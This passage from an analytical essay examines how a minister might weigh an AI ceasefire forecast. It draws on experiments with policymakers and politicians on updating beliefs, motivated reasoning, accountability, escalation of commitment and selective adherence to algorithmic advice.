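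Formally, this is the task Yaniv gave his students. If the minister ends up at 50 per cent, she has given the AI's figure a weight of 0.4. But the students answered fifteen questions with known answers, earned a shekel for a good answer, and had no audience. The minister has a single question whose answer nobody knows yet. Her staff will decide how the forecast reaches her, several people with strong preferences will see what she does, and some mistakes will harm her far more than others.

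### A stake no experimenter can set

Lives and the minister's own career depend on her decision. According to the earlier model of checking, she should therefore examine the forecast more carefully, and may then follow it more or less. Neither the Norwegian game show nor the Nairobi experiment with very high pay shows which, because the show didn't vary the prize at random and the students in Nairobi had no adviser.

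None of the experiments with officials described here varied what the officials actually stood to lose. An experimenter can't make one minister's mistakes deadlier than another's, and even small payments may cause problems. Vivalt and Coville (2023) decided not to pay for right answers in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* because they worried that policymakers would be afraid of giving wrong ones. Participants instead got a small gift and a chance to win a laptop, whatever they answered.

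The same experiment did include one decision that could have a real consequence. Participants divided a small sum between cash transfers to poor families, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's allocation, drawn at random. Before deciding, each person saw real results from studies of cash transfers, and the researchers varied which ones. People who saw larger benefits gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. People who saw less precise results gave them 8.4 points less. So evidence does influence people in this line of work when their decision may direct real money. But everyone had the same small chance of making the real decision, so the experiment can't show what effect a bigger stake would have had.

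An experiment by Nyhan and Reifler comes closer to testing a real threat. They sent letters to US state legislators warning that false statements could damage their reputations and cost them votes. Legislators who got the letters were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers, but they could have avoided bad ratings by making fewer checkable claims. The letters also reminded them of a risk they already faced. The experiment concerned what legislators said in public, not how they used advice.

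### Good news gets more weight

Vivalt and Coville's main experiment is close to the standard advice experiment. They recruited 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were aid-agency staff and researchers.

Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, and spread probabilities over the possible effects to show how sure they were. They then saw two invented study results and gave a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville calculated the equivalent of WOA. Because they knew how uncertain each person was, they could also work out how much that person should have changed their estimate.

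People gave the evidence more weight when it was better than they had expected. The difference was about 0.17 among answers with a weight between −0.5 and 1.5. It shrank to about 0.08 and was no longer significant when Vivalt and Coville kept only weights between 0 and 1. Only 55 per cent of the weights fell in this narrower range; in the rest, people moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

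If the minister reacts in the same way, the weight she gives the AI's forecast will depend on whether it is welcome. Suppose she gives bad news a weight of 0.40 and good news 0.57. A forecast of 35 per cent would lower her estimate from 60 per cent to 50, while an equally surprising forecast of 85 per cent would raise it to 74. She would treat two forecasts of the same quality differently because she hopes the ceasefire will last.

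Vivalt and Coville also report that people paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was, although this result was significant in only one of their three main tests. This is consistent with the allocations, where imprecise results did put people off, but perhaps less than they should have. People came closer to the ideal response when the researchers gave them the sample sizes of studies instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A ministry might therefore do better to tell the minister how many comparable ceasefires the 35 per cent is based on than to print a range around it.

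Policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers did and were surer of their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes. A minister who is too sure of her own estimate would give even a good forecast too little weight.

### Six months to learn very little

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who earned a bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right became better at rejecting wrong advice. The minister will have to wait six months, and she will learn little about the AI from one result. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be right about ceasefires like this one or too pessimistic, in which case the true chance of the ceasefire lasting is 60 per cent. The probability that the AI is too pessimistic would rise from 50 to 63 per cent if the ceasefire lasts and fall to 38 per cent if it collapses.

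She would need about twenty similar forecasts to be reasonably confident. If each ceasefire had a 35 per cent chance of lasting, as the AI forecast, the probability that twelve or more of the twenty would last is only about 2 per cent. If the true chance were 60 per cent, she should expect twelve to last. Few ministers stay in office long enough to see twenty comparable ceasefires.

Even a single result may be hard to interpret. The two sides may disagree about whether occasional shelling has ended the ceasefire. The minister's decision can also change the outcome. If she keeps the peacekeepers in place because of the forecast and they prevent a return to war, the AI will look wrong even though she was right to act on its warning.

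Slow and ambiguous feedback should make it harder for a senior official to tell good forecasts from bad ones. It has no obvious effect on how much she follows forecasts overall, which will depend on her general opinion of AI and of her own judgment. The experiments with officials don't test this, because they ended before anyone could learn from results.

### Politicians who must defend their answer

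The minister will have to explain her decision to people whose views she knows. The prime minister may want the agreement to look like a success, while the army may want to prepare for its failure. Because she has already told parliament that the ceasefire will hold, Tetlock's account predicts that she will look for reasons to think the AI is wrong.

An experiment with 889 Danish city councillors supports this prediction. Each saw a table about two suppliers of care for the elderly and said which performed better. The table gave raw numbers, so councillors had to work out that 83 per cent of one supplier's users were satisfied and 75 per cent of the other's. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B. Others saw one labelled municipal and the other private, and Danish politicians have long disagreed about which kind of supplier is better. The researchers had already asked councillors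 whether they preferred public or private services.

When the suppliers were called A and B, councillors' political views made no clear difference to how often they were right. When the labels were political, councillors were right more often if the better supplier was the kind they favoured. The researchers told some councillors beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The researchers also ran the same experiment with 2,109 members of the public. The table shows the estimated share of right answers among people with the strongest views.

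| | Evidence fits their views | Evidence contradicts their views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

In the elder-care experiment, having to justify their answers made councillors more biased and the public, if anything, less biased. The change among the public could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. In an experiment on schools, the same requirement made councillors spend 21 per cent longer reading the evidence. The elder-care results suggest that they may have used the extra effort to defend what they already believed.

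The effect came from councillors who had held office for at least five years. Those elected within the past year showed no change. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and to raise other considerations when they didn't. They may have learned in office that voters punish politicians who change their minds. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and long-serving councillors may differ from new ones in other ways.

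The wording of the requirement may also have contributed. People had to say what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent that they were right, which invites them to argue a case. Asking them how they had reached their answer would have been closer to the process accountability that tends to improve judgment. If the minister has to write a note on the AI forecast, it would be better to ask how the minister reached a decision than how the minister would defend it to an opponent.

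Giving politicians more evidence may not help. Baekgaard and colleagues expected that it would, but in their experiments with 954 Danish politicians, prior attitudes had more influence when there was more evidence, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. A minister who dislikes the 35 per cent forecast may find a forty-page annex more useful than a single page for attacking it.

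### Members of parliament and a failing programme

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one experiment, 382 of them read about a government loan programme that had cost $500 million. The department running it had projected that all the money would come back, but $50 million or $200 million was missing, depending on the version they read. The department now wanted another $100 million and projected that it would recover both the new money and the missing sum.

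Eighty-four per cent of the politicians voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep investing in something that is failing because of what has already been put into it. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, two of the researchers suggest that the same tendency can lead governments to escalate wars in which they have already lost many soldiers. A minister who has spent months on a ceasefire could similarly be reluctant to accept a forecast that it will fail.

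The vote may also have been a response to advice. Anyone who believed the department's new projection had a good reason to continue, whatever had happened to the first $500 million. Support was 86 per cent when the department had lost $50 million and 81 per cent when it had lost $200 million, which was a much larger forecasting error, and the difference in support wasn't significant. Politicians may have wanted to rescue the investment, or they may have trusted an adviser with a poor record. Varying the new projection while keeping the loss the same would help to separate these explanations.

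Half the politicians read a version in which the vote took place a month before an election and reporters were asking for their position. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, support was 81 per cent in this version and 86 per cent in the other. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 2. Among citizens, a fall of only 2 points was significant because there were more than eleven times as many of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that politicians are indifferent to an approaching election, and it only asked them to imagine one.

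An average can also hide opposite reactions. In another of the experiments, politicians chose between two economic plans, one described as the current policy. *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias* (Sheffer, 2019) examined whether men and women respond differently to being held accountable. In one statistical model, accountability appeared to make men less likely to stay with the current plan and women more likely to do so. If ministers also differ in this way, the average effect of scrutiny would be a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

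The only comparison involving real political risk concerns patience. Politicians chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. Reading about an election raised the sum they wanted for waiting by about $1 million among those with safe seats and $0.3 million among those with less safe ones. One might have expected a larger increase among those with less safe seats, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant, and the study didn't assign seat safety at random.

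### A forecast that passes through the staff

The minister will probably not see the AI's output herself. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often lack the time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their experiment. The people who brief her can change the AI's number before she decides how much weight to give it.

Suppose the minister's analyst thinks the ceasefire has a 55 per cent chance, sees the AI's forecast of 35 per cent, and gives it a weight of 0.5. He reports 45 per cent as the department's view. The minister starts at 60 per cent, also gives the advice a weight of 0.5, and ends at 52.5. She has moved halfway toward her analyst's figure but only 30 per cent of the way toward the AI's. Another official in the chain who weighted advice the same way would reduce the AI's influence further.

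This is a loss only if the AI is the best judge. The analyst may know something the AI doesn't, such as that one side's commander has just been replaced, and then his correction improves the forecast. But he may also know what the minister wants to hear, and auditors who know their supervisor's view tend to supply evidence that agrees with it. If he writes only that the ceasefire is "fragile", the minister can't tell how much of the original forecast is left.

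None of these experiments followed a forecast through a ministry. Banuri and colleagues found that policy experts in international organisations showed less confirmation bias after discussing evidence with their peers, so staff could remove some errors as well as add them before a forecast reaches the minister. A later reviewer could find out which they had done only if the ministry kept separate records of the AI's number, the analyst's number and the minister's first estimate.

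### When one mistake costs more than the other

Withdrawing peacekeepers before a ceasefire collapses gets people killed, which is a worse mistake than wasting money by keeping them there when it holds. Unequal penalties like these should affect what a minister does more than whether she believes the ceasefire will hold.

Suppose keeping the peacekeepers in place costs £20 million and prevents £100 million of harm if the fighting resumes. The official should keep them there whenever the chance of collapse is above 20 per cent. Her own estimate is 40 per cent and the AI's is 65, so she keeps them there either way. Someone who saw her decision might think she had followed the AI, although its forecast made no difference. If keeping them there cost £50 million, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and her decision would depend on how much weight she gave the AI. A weight of 0.3 would raise her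 estimate to 47.5 per cent and she would withdraw them, while a weight of 0.5 would raise it to 52.5 and she would keep them there.

A written forecast does, however, change the political penalties. Suppose that preparing for a collapse would lose her 60 points in career terms, since it means doubting her own agreement in public. An unexpected collapse would lose her 100, but if an inquiry later found that an AI system had warned her, she would lose 150 instead. Without the warning, preparing protects her career only if the chance of collapse is above 60 per cent. With it, the threshold drops to 40. So if she privately thinks the chance is 50 per cent, a written warning would lead her to prepare even if it didn't change her estimate.

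This should push her toward the forecast whether the forecast is good or bad. Fear of blame may have moved auditors and Kentucky's judges toward recommendations in the same way. Neither group made foreign policy, and the experiments with politicians didn't vary which kind of error would bring more blame.

The minister therefore has a reason to ignore the AI's warning, because she has committed herself, but also a reason to follow it, because the warning is on file. Which reason is stronger may depend on who else has seen it.

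### Following the advice that fits

The politicians and policymakers in these experiments received statistics, study results and departmental projections, but no forecasts from an AI system. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) summarises the nearest evidence on algorithms, which comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm in general or mainly when its advice matches what they already believe, a pattern they call selective adherence. They found no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but participants were more likely to accept its negative assessment of someone who belonged to an ethnic minority with a poor reputation.

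Selective adherence can look like good judgment in the records. Suppose a minister's office uses an AI system for 100 yes-or-no forecasts. The AI is right in 75 of them, the minister's first answers are right in 60, and the AI's errors are unrelated to hers. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her and switches to the AI's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
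|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 75 | 25 |
| AI agrees with her first answer | 45 | 10 |
| She disagrees at first, then switches | 12 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Her final answer matches the AI's | 57 (76%) | 16 (64%) |

When a forecast disagrees with her first answer, she switches to it equally often whether it is right or wrong. Her final answers still match right forecasts 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but only because her first answers were better than chance, so the gap doesn't show that she can tell right forecasts from wrong ones. The follow rate avoids this problem because it counts only disagreements.

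Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people recruited online to choose job applicants with the help of scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Some participants saw scores that were biased against one group. People changed the biased scores more often than the fair ones, so they relied less on the worse advice. Yet about 60 per cent of those who saw biased scores didn't report a bias when asked, and people with more negative attitudes toward the applicants were more likely to miss it.

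This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human to catch an AI's errors. If the AI makes the same mistake as the minister about one side in the war, she is the person least likely to notice. A colleague who expects something different is more likely to notice the error, but also more likely to reject a correct forecast.

### Direction and size

*In a league of their own* divides research on political elites into work that stresses how politicians differ from the public and work that stresses how similar they are. Experiments that give both groups the same task suggest that how much they differ depends on the task.

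Politicians and citizens react in much the same way to how a choice is worded. Sheffer and colleagues asked 154 politicians to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease. When the options were described as gains, 41 per cent chose the risky response, compared with 80 per cent when the same options were described as losses. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. A minister may therefore react differently to a forecast that a ceasefire has a 35 per cent chance of lasting than to the same forecast worded as a 65 per cent chance of collapse, so her staff could show her both versions.

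The Danish results suggest that not every effect found in the public carries over to officials. Someone who had tested only the public would have recommended making councillors justify their answers, which would probably have made them more biased. The public and councillors have different reasons to be consistent. Career civil servants may differ from both, because their job doesn't require them to defend a party's promises. Kahan and colleagues found that judges and lawyers were less politically biased than the public when they assessed legal information, so a professional role can also protect people from bias.

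Claims about the direction of an effect are therefore safest when the reason for it in the experiment also applies to the official. A public commitment gives a minister more reason to resist an unwelcome forecast than it gave Tetlock's participants, and both the councillors and the members of parliament behaved as if consistency mattered to them. A written warning gives her a reason to protect herself, as it does an auditor. She may also have a similar reason to give good news extra weight, since she wants the ceasefire to last. It is much less clear whether a larger stake will make her follow the AI more or less, because neither the theory nor the experiments with officials predict a direction.

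The evidence for the size of these effects is much weaker. The Danish gap of 54 percentage points applies to councillors with the strongest views, who were reading one small table in which the suppliers differed by about 8 points. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between policymakers and online workers in how much extra weight they gave good news. But there were few policymakers, and their extra weight could be from about 0.34 lower to 0.29 higher than the online workers', which was only about 0.12. A ministry can't use these figures to predict whether its minister will give an AI forecast a weight of 0.2 or 0.8.
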